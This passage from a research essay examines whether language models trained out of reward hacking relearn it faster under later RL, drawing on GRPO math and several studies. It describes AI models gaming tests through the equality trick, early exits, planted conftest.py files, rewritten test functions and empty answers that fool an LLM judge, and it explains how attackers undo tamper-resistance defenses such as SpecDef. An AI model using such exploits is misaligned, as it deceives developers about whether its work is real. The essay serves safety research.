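Solving the two equations with η = 1 gives the exact times, where each bracket stands for its value at the threshold minus its value at the start:

T_supervised = [ ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) ]

T_RL = [ 2 ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p ]

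With a threshold of 0.25 and a starting probability of 0.01, supervised training needs about 3.8 units of time and RL needs about 103. If the starting probability is 0.0001, supervised training needs about 8.4 units and RL about 10,013. Making the trick a hundred times rarer roughly doubles the supervised time and multiplies the RL time by 97.

If p₀ were exactly zero, RL would never find the trick. The analysis in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) has to assume that the starting probability of success is above zero. A language model rarely gives an output a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in a trillion has the same effect in any run a company could afford.

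Theorists often study RL in simplified models of this kind. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses a more general version and lists exact gradients and a single input among its main simplifications. The two-choice model shares both and also lacks the internal features that can survive corrective training. It therefore can't represent the difference between suppression and removal, but it shows the effect a low starting probability can have without that difference.

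### Dividing by the spread of the group

Many RL runs on language models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model samples a group of answers, often 8 or 16. GRPO scores them, subtracts the group's average score from each, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result is each answer's advantage, which determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely, and how strongly.

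When successes are rare, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it magnifies them. If k of the N answers in a group earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each rewarded answer has an advantage of

√((N − k)/k),

as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives. One hack in a group of 16 gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, while each of eight hacks would get only 1.

In very large groups, the standard deviation settles at √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the plain policy gradient by this leaves

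dθ/dt = η√(p(1 − p)),

which agrees with the large-group limit in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025). The time to reach a threshold then grows only as 1/√p₀, so a trick that is a hundred times rarer takes about ten times as long.

But this requires several hacks in a typical group. If hacks are rarer than one per group, most groups contain none. All their scores are then equal, and the hack gets no push at all. A group that does contain one gives it an advantage of √(N − 1), which is as large as the advantage can get, however rare hacks become. On average,

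dθ/dt ≈ ηp√(N − 1),

so the time grows as 1/p₀ again. These are the times to reach 0.25 in the two-choice model:

| Training | From p₀ = 0.01 | From p₀ = 0.0001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 3.8 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| Plain policy gradient | 103 | 10,013 | 97 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 17 | 198 | 11 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 30 | about 2,600 | about 86 |

The ratios are more informative than the times, because a researcher would normally choose a different learning rate for each kind of training. With groups of 16, the softening almost disappears. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes it as increasing the raw success rate, as plain policy gradient does. Two laboratories that retrain the same corrected model with different versions of GRPO could therefore get quite different relearning times.

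The softening also weakens when honest programs earn reward. If a share q of the answers solve the problem, the standard deviation stays near √(q(1 − q)) even when hacks are extremely rare. Each hack then gets an advantage of about √((1 − q)/q), so the total push from hacks is again proportional to p. This advantage is about 2 when q = 0.2 and about 1 when q = 0.5. GRPO also reinforces the honest solutions, which compete with the hack.

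### The effect of the starting rate in a real model

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) varied the starting rate of several hacks and measured how soon RL made them common. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on math problems, with another language model judging the answers. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no content, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". By itself, the model produced only 19 of these empty answers in 174,760, and none became common in three RL runs of 300 steps.

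They therefore added 14 types of empty answer to a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and then ran GRPO. They had already calculated the expected number of rewards per step for each type as the number of samples multiplied by the rate at which the model produced that type and the rate at which the judge accepted it.

The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems. In all 12, the first type it exploited was the one with the highest expected number of rewards. On a log-log plot of the step at which exploitation began against this number, the slope was −1.03. A time proportional to 1/p₀ would give a slope of −1, and the softened 1/√p₀ would give −0.5.

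This is what the formulas above suggest for their setup. Each group had only 8 answers, so a type that the model produced 4% of the time appeared in fewer than a third of groups. The most exploitable judges also accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems from the start, which kept the standard deviation up. The slope is less certain than it looks, though, because it comes from 12 runs that started from only three fine-tuned models and covered a fairly narrow range of starting rates.

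### What a slow return can mean

Suppose a model uses the equality trick with probability 0.0001 after corrective training, and a never-hacking control uses it with probability 0.01. If the two models are otherwise identical, the corrected one takes about 97 times as long to reach the threshold under plain policy gradient. Correction has only made the trick rarer in this example, but a researcher who ran only that test might conclude that it had removed the trick and even given some protection against it.

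In the supervised test, the corrected model would take only 2.2 times as long. For it to take 97 times as long, the trick's starting probability would have to be about 10⁻¹⁶¹. Even over-suppression by tens of nats, like that in Kaleem's unlearned models, adds only tens of units to the supervised time. A very slow return under supervision is therefore hard to explain by a low starting probability. More likely, the model has to rebuild features it has lost, as in the earlier network with two weights, or corrective training has made it slower to learn in general. Testing a control habit would help distinguish these two explanations, since general damage should slow the relearning of any habit.

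A fast return under RL is ambiguous in the same way. If the corrected model starts with a 0.01 probability of trying the trick and the control starts at 0.0001, plain policy gradient gives savings of 99%, while supervised training gives about 55%. Yet a sample of a few dozen programs could easily contain no hacks from either model. The RL result still matters to the company, which wants to know how soon the trick would return on flawed tests, whatever the reason. But it is poor evidence of how much the weights retain beyond a slightly higher tendency to try the trick.

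Researchers can also count the rewarded hacks, rather than the RL steps, that each model needs to reach the threshold. Under plain policy gradient in the two-choice model, the expected number exactly equals the supervised time (3.8 or 8.4, in the same units), because each sampled hack acts as one supervised example. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, an empty answer earned between 234 and 804 rewards before its use rose sharply. If a corrected model returns to the trick after far fewer rewarded hacks than the control needs, finding the trick earlier can't be the only reason for its head start.

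RL may also bring back a different exploit. If correction has made the equality trick very rare but left early exits a little more common, RL will probably reinforce early exits first. Once early exits fill most of each group, the equality trick rarely appears and is reinforced only slightly when it does. In some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second type of empty answer later displaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. In one run, this did not happen because the second type had already vanished from the model's answers. The researcher should therefore record the total rate of hacking as well as the rate of the original trick. Supervised retraining avoids the problem because the researcher chooses which exploit to show.

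### How long first discovery takes

Knowing how long models take to find a loophole for the first time helps in interpreting a relearning time under RL. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) released a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, learns to hack without any examples or hints. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests will evaluate the program but doesn't show the function. If the model defines its own run_tests, that version replaces the real one, and the program only has to pass the model's own tests.

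In an earlier version of the environment, Qwen3-4B tried this in about 0.09% of its programs before RL and began to hack regularly after about 80 to 100 steps. Each step used 256 programs in groups of 16, so at the initial rate the model would make one attempt about every four steps, and only about 1.4% of groups would contain one. Early in training, GRPO is therefore well inside the range where learning time grows as 1/p₀, and a modest difference in starting rate could move the onset of regular hacking by dozens of steps.

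Wong and colleagues repeated their main runs with ten random seeds. On the standard set of problems, where the model initially solved 20%, all ten runs had started hacking by step 400. On an easier set, where it initially solved 49%, only 60% of the runs had, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Training on the easier set for another 400 steps changed the results only slightly, so the remaining runs probably weren't about to start hacking.

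This fits the formula for the advantage, which reinforces a hack about twice as strongly when the model solves 20% of the problems as when it solves 49%. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues found that in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the model exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Part of the delay that Wong and colleagues measured may come from how they defined hacking. They counted a run as hacking when hacks outnumbered correct answers, which takes more hacks on an easier set because the model gives more correct answers. Still, both results support the earlier advice to compare models that solve equal shares of the problems.

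*SimHack* gives a better idea of how much onset varies by chance. It reports 305 runs with the same loophole, using Qwen3-4B and a smaller model, and defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the samples hack. For each of eight training recipes, it repeatedly split ten Qwen3-4B runs into two halves and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, and by 45% for one ordering of the problems. One recipe had zero error, probably because none of its runs reached onset and all were assigned the final step instead. Without that recipe, the average error rises to about 27%.

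A relearning experiment with five seeds per model could therefore easily show a 1.3-fold speed-up when there is no real difference. A larger effect, such as the threefold speed-up in the earlier invented example, would be easier to distinguish from chance, but a single run of each model would still be hard to interpret.

The number of samples per step can also affect relearning speed. In *SimHack*, increasing the group size from 16 to 32 or 64 could make hacking start sooner. This makes sense when hacks are rare, because each step then has more chances to find one. A result like "the model relearned the hack in 40 steps" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many programs the model wrote at each step.

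Presenting easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orderings did. An easy-first ordering leaves the hard problems for later, when fewer correct solutions compete with hacks. This does not necessarily contradict the result from Wong and colleagues, whose easy set stayed easy throughout.

The 1/p₀ rule is less useful for comparing different models, because a higher starting hack rate does not always bring an earlier onset. It can also fail when comparing different behaviors. In a second environment in *SimHack*, the model could pass by satisfying only the examples in the prompt. At first, many samples did this with flawed algorithms and far fewer with hard-coded answers, but hard-coding came to dominate. This is probably because hard-coding works on every problem, so rewarding it on one makes it more likely on others, while a particular flawed algorithm helps with only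 one. Lyu and colleagues' experiment was an easier test of the rule, because every run began from the same base model with nearly the same training, and all the hacks were short strings that could be used on any problem.

### Supervised examples that RL amplifies

Supervised training can also speed up later RL. In the two-choice model, raising p from 0.0001 to 0.01 takes about 4.6 units of supervised training and shortens later RL by about 9,900 units. A few demonstrations could therefore let RL quickly find a hack that it would otherwise almost never find, while most of the model's samples still look honest.

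*Countdown-Code* reports a similar result. Its task comes from the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that everything passes. The researchers can check each solution against the original puzzle, so they know exactly when the model has cheated.

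They first trained eight models with RL alone, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the RL. They had kept only solutions that passed the tests, but o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle, so about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200) were hacks.

After fine-tuning on data that included a few demonstrations of hacking, the models still hacked at a rate of nearly zero. RL then taught several of them the exploit within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the demonstrations from the fine-tuning data and ran the same RL on that model, hacking stayed near zero throughout, so the demonstrations caused the difference even though their effect was barely visible before RL began.

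The form of the hack also suggests that RL amplified what the demonstrations had taught. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from RL alone, always changed the target. These are different models, so the demonstrations may not explain the difference. Repeating the comparison with a single model that can learn to hack with or without demonstrations would show whether they determined the exploit.

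The researchers also varied the share of hacks in a fine-tuning set of fixed size. All three small models began hacking later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share mainly affected the speed, since hacking eventually reached about 80% in every case. In the other two models, hacking also leveled off at a lower rate when the share was 5%. The two-choice model can't explain this lower plateau, because its RL always ends with the trick taking over, while a real model can settle on solving the puzzles before the hack becomes common.

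Even when hacks made up 1.2% of the fine-tuning data, Llama-3.1-8B's hack rate stayed near zero throughout RL, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The same demonstrations may have raised the starting probability of hacking less in these models, or RL may have found honest solutions more easily. The published hack rates can't distinguish these explanations, but measuring the probability each model assigned to a written-out hack just before RL could.

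These results also matter for corrective training. Suppose the company fine-tunes its coding model on supposedly honest solutions from another model, selected with the same flawed tests. If 1% of those solutions use the equality trick, the fine-tuning will keep teaching the model to use it occasionally. The model could then pass a check of a few dozen programs and still return to the trick quickly under RL, even if nothing from its original hacking had survived. Fine-tuning the never-hacking control on the same data would reveal the problem, because the control would learn the trick too.

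## Whether corrected reward hackers relearn their hacks faster

Beigi and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a corrected reward hacker relearns to hack faster. They let a coding model learn to hack, switched it to a reward it couldn't hack, and then switched it back. As in the earlier example, hacking took 164 steps to appear the first time and only 22 to return, which is 7.5 times as fast. However, they compared the corrected model only with the original model, before any RL, so past hacking is one of several possible reasons for the difference.

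### From hacking to honest code and back

The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, trained on 3,200 competitive programming problems without seeing the tests. Its reward was the share of tests it passed in an incomplete test suite. A program could exploit weaknesses in the software that ran the tests by using the equality trick, quitting early with Python's exit command, or planting a configuration file called conftest.py that interferes with the testing. A complete test suite, not used in this training, gave the true score. Beigi and colleagues counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the training tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

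In one example from Beigi and colleagues, the model was already using the equality trick at step 40, but its pass rate on the complete tests kept rising to a peak of 49% at about step 100. It then fell to 12% while the hack rate climbed toward 65%. They dated the onset of hacking to around step 164, the first checkpoint where the hack rate was at least 25% in two evaluations in a row.

Near step 180, when the hack rate was about 40%, they made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward. In the copy trained with the true reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, and the share of honest solutions recovered to nearly half. After 80 steps they restored the hackable reward without telling the model, and the hack rate rose back to 25% in 22 steps.

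During those 80 honest steps, a score for how well the model could reason about exploits stayed near 0.73, compared with 0.74 at the time of the copy. Beigi and colleagues take this as a sign that the true reward stopped the model from using its exploits but left the capability in place.

### What the reasoning score measures

To calculate the score, they collected a fixed set of programs that passed the training tests but failed the complete ones. They showed the model each program with its task and asked whether the program solves the task, whether a limited evaluator, such as an incomplete test suite, would accept it, and whether there is a concrete way it could pass the evaluator while failing the task. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the answers from 0 to 5. The score is the share of programs for which all three answers got at least a 4.

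The score rose before hacking did. It passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before hacking began, and leveled off at 0.77. It also predicted later hacking. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, those with a low score averaged a 5% hack rate twenty steps later, and those with a high score averaged 37%.

But the score measures a model's capability, not its disposition. The model is shown the offending program, and the questions already suggest that a test might miss a fault, so a good code reviewer should do well even if it would never write such a program. In a comparison of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score, 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. Instruction-tuned versions also scored higher than base versions in all three model families tested, so part of the score may reflect general skill at answering questions.

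Training on the true reward is unlikely to remove this ability, since noticing that a program is wrong helps a model write correct ones. The steady score is therefore good evidence that the ability survived, but weak evidence of whether the model was still disposed to hack.

### Closed exploits and random rewards

Three other copies each trained with two of the three exploits closed, and each moved to the one that remained. After 60 steps, the equality trick appeared in 61% of programs from the copy that could still use it. The corresponding figures were 54% for the configuration file and 49% for early exits. Each copy got better at explaining its remaining exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began to use that exploit more.

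These copies show that a model can change exploits quickly, but they were already hacking when the reward changed, so they don't show how a corrected model behaves. Beigi and colleagues report only a total hack rate for the 22-step return, so we can't tell whether the same exploits came back in the same proportions or a previously minor one became the most common.

Two more copies trained under different conditions, one with all three exploits closed and the other with a random number between 0 and 1 as the reward for every program. The table shows the reasoning scores of four of the copies at the end of this training.

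| Reward after step 180 | Reasoning score | Hackable reward restored? |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable, unchanged | 0.78 | Never withdrawn |
| All three exploits closed | 0.73 | No |
| True reward | 0.71 | Yes, after 80 steps |
| Random | About 0.15 | No |

Under the random reward, the score fell over 70 steps to about the level of an honest model, and only 4% to 7% of programs still looked like hacks. Beigi and colleagues never restored the hackable reward in this copy, so they have no relearning time for it. Without one, these results don't establish that random rewards removed what honest training had only suppressed.

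The fall in the score could be explained in other ways. A random reward is unrelated to what the model writes, so on average it pushes the model neither toward hacking nor away from it. Something else must have brought the hack rate down from 40%. GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If this training did, the penalty would have been the only steady push, and it would have pulled both the hack rate and the score back toward their starting values.

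Alternatively, the 70 steps of noise may have damaged the model in general. The judges rated how clear and specific the answers were, without seeing any test results, so a model that gave vaguer answers than before would score lower even if it had forgotten nothing. Measuring how many problems this copy could still solve would help distinguish general damage from forgetting.

Restoring the hackable reward would have been the most informative next step. If hacking had returned in about 22 steps despite the low score, we could have ruled out the ability to explain exploits as the cause of fast relearning. If it had taken 164 steps and the model could still code well, we would have had much better evidence that the score tracks something that affects relearning.

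### How much of the speed-up comes from past hacking

Some of the speed-up may come from the roughly 260 steps of RL that only the corrected model had been through. The experiment lacks the never-hacking control from the two-by-two design, a copy of the original model trained for 260 steps on the true reward before it gets the hackable one. Beigi and colleagues mention training with a hardened reward as well as the hackable and random ones, so they may already have had a model that could serve as this control.

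The control could change the result in either direction. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution that included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then used RL to reward it for breaking these rules. When they rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as math problems, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests halfway through RL, compared with 82% for the original model. Both ended at about the same rate. A model trained on the constitution without the rule against harm learned about as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule.

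In the same study, models trained never to game evaluations still learned to hack coding tasks when RL rewarded hacking. None were corrected hackers, and their earlier training was quite different from RL on programming problems. But the results show that earlier training can slow the learning of bad behavior even when it did not cover that behavior. If honest RL has the same effect, the speed-up from past hacking could be larger than 7.5.

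A difference in coding skill probably doesn't explain why hacking returned so fast. When the hackable reward came back, the corrected model was solving nearly half of its problems honestly, about as many as at its best in the first run. That level of skill should have delayed hacking.

The starting hack rate is a more serious problem, because the speed of relearning under RL depends heavily on it. The corrected model was still hacking in 3% of its programs, and Beigi and colleagues don't give the rate for the original model. In the two-choice model from the previous section, plain policy gradient takes about 34 units of time to go from 3% to 25%, and 7.5 times as long to reach 25% from 0.4%. With GRPO in groups of 16, a starting rate of about 0.3% gives the same ratio. So if the original model hacked in 0.3% or 0.4% of its programs, the difference in starting rates alone could account for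 the whole speed-up. An even lower rate for the original model would predict a larger speed-up than the one observed.

The corrected model was also only partly corrected. If it wrote 256 programs per step, about eight would be hacks, so training could reward hacking from the first step. The company's model showed no hacks in any trial.

In the forecasting results, checkpoints from before hacking first took off that had a hack rate below 5% and a high reasoning score had an average hack rate of 37% twenty steps later. The corrected model also had a hack rate below 5% and a high score, and it took 22 steps to reach 25%, so its hacking increased, if anything, slightly more slowly than in checkpoints that had never been corrected.

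This suggests that 80 steps of honest RL returned the model to roughly its state shortly before hacking became frequent. It doesn't suggest that a period of frequent hacking made the model any quicker to hack. The earlier checkpoints had also already trained for more than a hundred steps under the hackable reward. The comparison is rough because the 37% is an average over many checkpoints and the onset rule requires two high readings in a row.

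Onset times varied between runs in *SimHack*, but probably not enough for chance to explain a 7.5-fold difference. However, Beigi and colleagues used one model for the switch, don't report how many times they ran it, and made the copies only about 16 steps after hacking began. A model that had hacked for much longer might relearn faster. Replications are hard to find, and so are similar tests after longer correction.

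### What longer correction might do

Eighty steps is a short correction. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the internal representations behind a suppressed behavior started to decay only well after the behavior had stopped, so longer honest training might slow relearning a great deal. The two-choice model shows that it could do this without removing anything.

Suppose the trick no longer earns any reward and honest programs always do. Plain policy gradient then lowers the probability p of the trick at the rate

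dp/dt = −ηp²(1 − p)².

When p is small, this gives approximately

p ≈ 1/(ηt).

RL can only penalize hacks that the model still produces, so making the trick ten times rarer takes about ten times as much correction. Supervised training on honest programs slows down in the same way. The corrected model's hack rate fell even more slowly, from 6% after 20 steps to 3% later. If it had been 3% at step 80 and then followed the formula, it would not have reached 0.1% until about step 2,400.

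Relearning time under plain policy gradient grows roughly as 1/p, so doubling the length of the correction would roughly double the relearning time, even if the weights still contained everything the model had learned about the hack. A researcher who saw relearning time grow in proportion to the length of the correction could easily mistake this for evidence that the correction was gradually removing the hack.

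Retraining copies on supervised examples as well would help distinguish the two, because in the two-choice model, halving the starting probability adds only about 0.7 units to supervised relearning time.

### Old hacks and new ones

A company whose model starts hacking again after correction would want to know whether the model has returned to an old hack or found a new one. Several experiments show that this can be hard to tell, even when researchers can watch the whole process.

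In *From Rebound to Remedy*, reward hacking disappeared and came back within a single RL run. Two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, could rewrite the function that tested their programs, but were not told to. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

Many programs rewrote the test function from the first step, but they usually replaced it with real checks that the model's own solution then failed. After about ten steps, the models mostly gave this up and tried to solve the problems, but they weren't good at it. Even when trained without access to the test function, the two models solved only 15% and 7% of the test problems. After about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that can't fail, and hacking soon dominated. Both models followed this pattern with all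 five random seeds.

The models went back to rewriting the tests, but the version that succeeded was new. The old version had seldom worked and there was no corrective training, so the rebound does not show a model relearning a successful hack after correction. The study suggests that practicing honest solutions taught the models more about what would pass. A simpler explanation is that rewriting tests with print statements was rare at first and took about 25 steps of RL to become common.

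Hacking in this study returned sooner when fewer honest solutions counted toward each update. This fits both explanations. It also means that the 22 steps in Beigi and colleagues' experiment partly reflect how hard their problems were. Hacking might have returned sooner on problems that the corrected model could rarely solve.

A penalty can also replace one hack with another. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the Countdown puzzle described in the previous section. After a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, the model hacked in 4.7% of its answers. In 2.0% it substituted a trivial test, in 1.6% it removed the check that each number appears only once, and in the rest it used other tricks. Their monitor could detect only the trivial tests. RL without a penalty made trivial tests the most common response.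 Penalizing every detected hack eliminated trivial tests, but the model removed the number check in about 26% of its answers.

The model replaced the original hack with one it had already used before RL began, almost as often as the trivial tests. Someone who tracked only the original hack would therefore see a perfect correction. *Countdown-Code* penalized every hack, including the kinds that Ward and colleagues' monitor missed, and its model's honest performance recovered and kept improving. So the choice of hacks to penalize may matter as much as the size of the penalty.

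Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, corrected the reward itself. They trained a language model to act as a counselor, with rewards from a second model that had learned which replies clinical psychologists prefer. The counselor's reward kept rising, but its performance on a separate counseling benchmark eventually fell. It had picked up habits that the reward model scored highly, such as starting about 60% of its replies with "Okay". To correct this, they had another language model look for such habits during training and write a penalty for each one, 20 in total.

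They also used these findings to repair the reward model, retraining it on its original 30,000 or so comparisons plus about 15,000 new ones that ranked a reply with none of the 20 habits above a reply with at least one. When they trained a counselor on the repaired reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. This time the penalty writer listed 15 habits, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the earlier ones.

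The two lists overlap more than that suggests. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both under the same name. At least six other habits on the new list closely resemble old ones, including restating what the client has just said before asking a question, and offering a menu of possible answers. About five seem to be new, such as ending a conversation with a curt "Night." The labels also depend on what the penalty writer notices. Measuring how much the repair changed the counselor's habits would require knowing how much the list varies between two runs with the same reward model.

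Baldo and colleagues appear to have started the second counselor from the model they had before any RL, so no earlier hacking could have carried over. It still developed several of the same habits as the first, which shows that a model can rediscover an old hack without having retained it, if the reward still favors the hack and the model finds it easily. A corrected model that returns to its old exploit may therefore be learning it just as a fresh model would.

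In a creative-writing version of the experiment, the penalty writer added a penalty for excessively long stories at step 25 and again at step 45. The system drops a penalty only after a step in which no story triggers it, so excessive length seems to have disappeared briefly and then returned. This happened with only one of the 15 penalties in that run, and many of the others were never dropped. The run is too coarse to show whether the habit spread faster the second time.

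*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new models from scratch on reward functions it had repaired with human feedback, and the repairs mostly held. It recommends training a new model for about as many steps as the repair used, because longer training can undermine the repaired reward.

Hacking can return even when nobody has corrected it. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that several models learned to hack, lost nearly all their reward, and then learned to hack again "more robustly" in the same run. The researchers don't know why. The reward included a smaller part for correctly formatted reasoning, so a reward near zero suggests that the models' output had broken down altogether. If so, the hacking may have returned as part of a general recovery.

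### A more informative experiment

Golechha and colleagues provide much of what a better test would need. Their coding environments contain the same three exploits that Beigi and colleagues used, and they have published the environments and many of their trained models. They also trained models with the same RL but with the exploits disabled. If these models were given the same corrective training as the hackers, they could serve as controls that never hacked.

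A researcher could take one of their hacking models, train it on the true reward, and save copies after 20, 80, 320 and 1,280 steps. A model that had never hacked would receive the same total amount of honest and corrective RL. The researcher would then restore the hackable reward for every copy and measure each exploit's starting rate and relearning time separately.

The repeated copies would show how the savings change with longer correction. Half of the runs could replace the old exploit with a different one, which would help separate memory of the old one from a general readiness to look for ways around the tests.

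## Training that slows relearning without erasing the behavior

Slow relearning of the equality trick is weak evidence that correction removed it, partly because developers can make relearning slow on purpose. Anyone can download and fine-tune an open-weight model, whose weights are public. A developer who has trained such a model to refuse harmful requests, or to forget dangerous biology, therefore wants that training to survive fine-tuning by others. Several methods are meant to make it survive, and at least some of them leave the unwanted content in the model.

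### Harder to train, with the same outputs

In gradient descent, the most sharply curved direction of the loss limits the learning rate. If the curvature in some direction is L, a learning rate above 2/L makes each step overshoot by more than the last, and training diverges. The whole network usually shares one learning rate, so a single sharply curved direction can slow learning in all the others.

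A hypothetical network has two weights that affect the loss independently. The first controls how often the network uses the trick, and the curvature along it is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, retraining removes a tenth of the first weight's remaining error at each step, so the error halves in about 7 steps. If someone raises the curvature along the second weight to a million, the learning rate has to stay below 0.000002. Halving the error on the first weight then takes about 350,000 steps, even though the first weight hasn't changed.

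Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, do something similar to large models with a method called SpecDef. It takes the weight matrix W of a layer and multiplies its largest singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs, by a factor α. This gives a new matrix W′. SpecDef then adds a layer C that shrinks the same directions by the same factor, so that

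C·W′ = W.

The two layers together compute what W computed alone, so the model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding. But the loss becomes much more sharply curved, because the lower bound on its largest curvature rises with these singular values.

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five layers of a Llama model that had already unlearned dangerous biology through another method, ELM. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning brought the model above 60% on WMDP's biology questions within about 33 steps at four of five learning rates, and in 120 steps at the lowest. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, every run broke down almost immediately, and accuracy stayed around 20%. Even with α at a billion, SpecDef changed the model's scores on several standard tests of general ability by a point at most.

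Since SpecDef does not change what the model computes, it can't have removed anything that ELM left behind. Rosati and colleagues confirmed this by reversing the effect. An attacker can split a layer with a very large singular value into several layers with smaller ones, for example

10,000 = 10 × 10 × 10 × 10.

In a test with one altered layer, the biology knowledge returned within a few training steps once enough layers had been added, but not before. The number of added layers grows only with the logarithm of α, and raising α from 10,000 to a billion would raise its base-10 logarithm from four to nine. An attacker who recognizes the added layers can also just multiply each pair back together.

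They also prove that this weakness is general. Under standard assumptions about the network and its data, large weight matrices are the only way to raise the curvature without limit while preserving the outputs, and an attacker can always split those matrices. The proof doesn't cover methods that remove knowledge, because rearranging layers can't restore what the weights no longer contain.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

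Other methods train the resistance into the model. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed an early version called MLAC. At each round, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on a task the developer wants to block and measures how well the copy does. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would work less well, while training the model to keep doing a permitted task. In outline, it minimizes

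(loss on the permitted task) − λ × (loss on the blocked task after simulated fine-tuning)

where λ sets the weight of the second goal. The aim is to find weights that suit the permitted task but from which gradient descent makes little progress on the blocked one. Henderson and colleagues tried this on a small language model, which they wanted to identify people's professions from their biographies but not their gender. They compared it with a randomly initialized model, a sensible benchmark because an attacker can always start from scratch. They also noted that an attacker might undo the block by resetting part of the network.

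Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the idea to large language models with a method called TAR. It starts with ordinary unlearning, which pushes the model's activations on dangerous text toward random vectors. Then, in each of 750 rounds, it simulates attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps and updates the original weights to minimize

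λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

E is the average over the simulated attacks, and L_TR is low when the attacked model still fails on the dangerous material. L_retain keeps the model's predictions and activations on ordinary text close to their original values. TAR avoids differentiating through a whole attack by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original weights.

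The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high error on dangerous text, as MLAC does, the model learned to make the attacker's error spike for the first few steps, after which the attack succeeded. When they instead rewarded high entropy, which means spreading predictions evenly over possible next tokens, the simulated attacks failed throughout.

On WMDP's biology questions, the Llama model protected with TAR averaged 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. A model treated with RMU averaged 64.9%, and the unprotected model scored 70.5%. TAR lowered general knowledge scores by about 11 points on average across biology, chemistry and computer security. It helped less with refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts got harmful answers from the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

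Representation noising, or RepNoise, which Rosati and a partly different group introduced in 2024, changes the activations without simulating any attack. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how it trains the model to reduce

Σ distance( activations on harmful text, random noise ), summed over layers.

If the activations carry no usable information about harmful text, later training should have little to build on. In the original tests, the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

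Sharpness-aware unlearning, from 2025, flattens the loss around the unlearned weights. It uses sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a general technique that trains a network to do well even after the worst small change to its weights. Applied to unlearning, the objective is

minimize over θ: max{ L_forget(θ + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ } + λ·L_retain(θ)

where L_forget is low when the model fails to produce the forgotten material, δ is a change in the weights, and ρ limits its size. If no small change brings the material back, the first few steps of relearning shouldn't either. However, this protects the model only within the distance ρ. Rosati and colleagues also point out that flat regions allow higher learning rates, so an attacker may be able to cross them quickly.

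They also doubt two other ways to slow relearning. Bad local minima that trap gradient descent are rare in large networks and hard to find, and noisy training can escape them. Moving the weights far from the unwanted behavior is difficult because pretrained weights are already close to good settings for many tasks. Distance did predict resistance to relearning in the image classifiers of *From Dormant to Deleted*, so this second objection may apply more strongly to language models.

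### What happens when the training settings change

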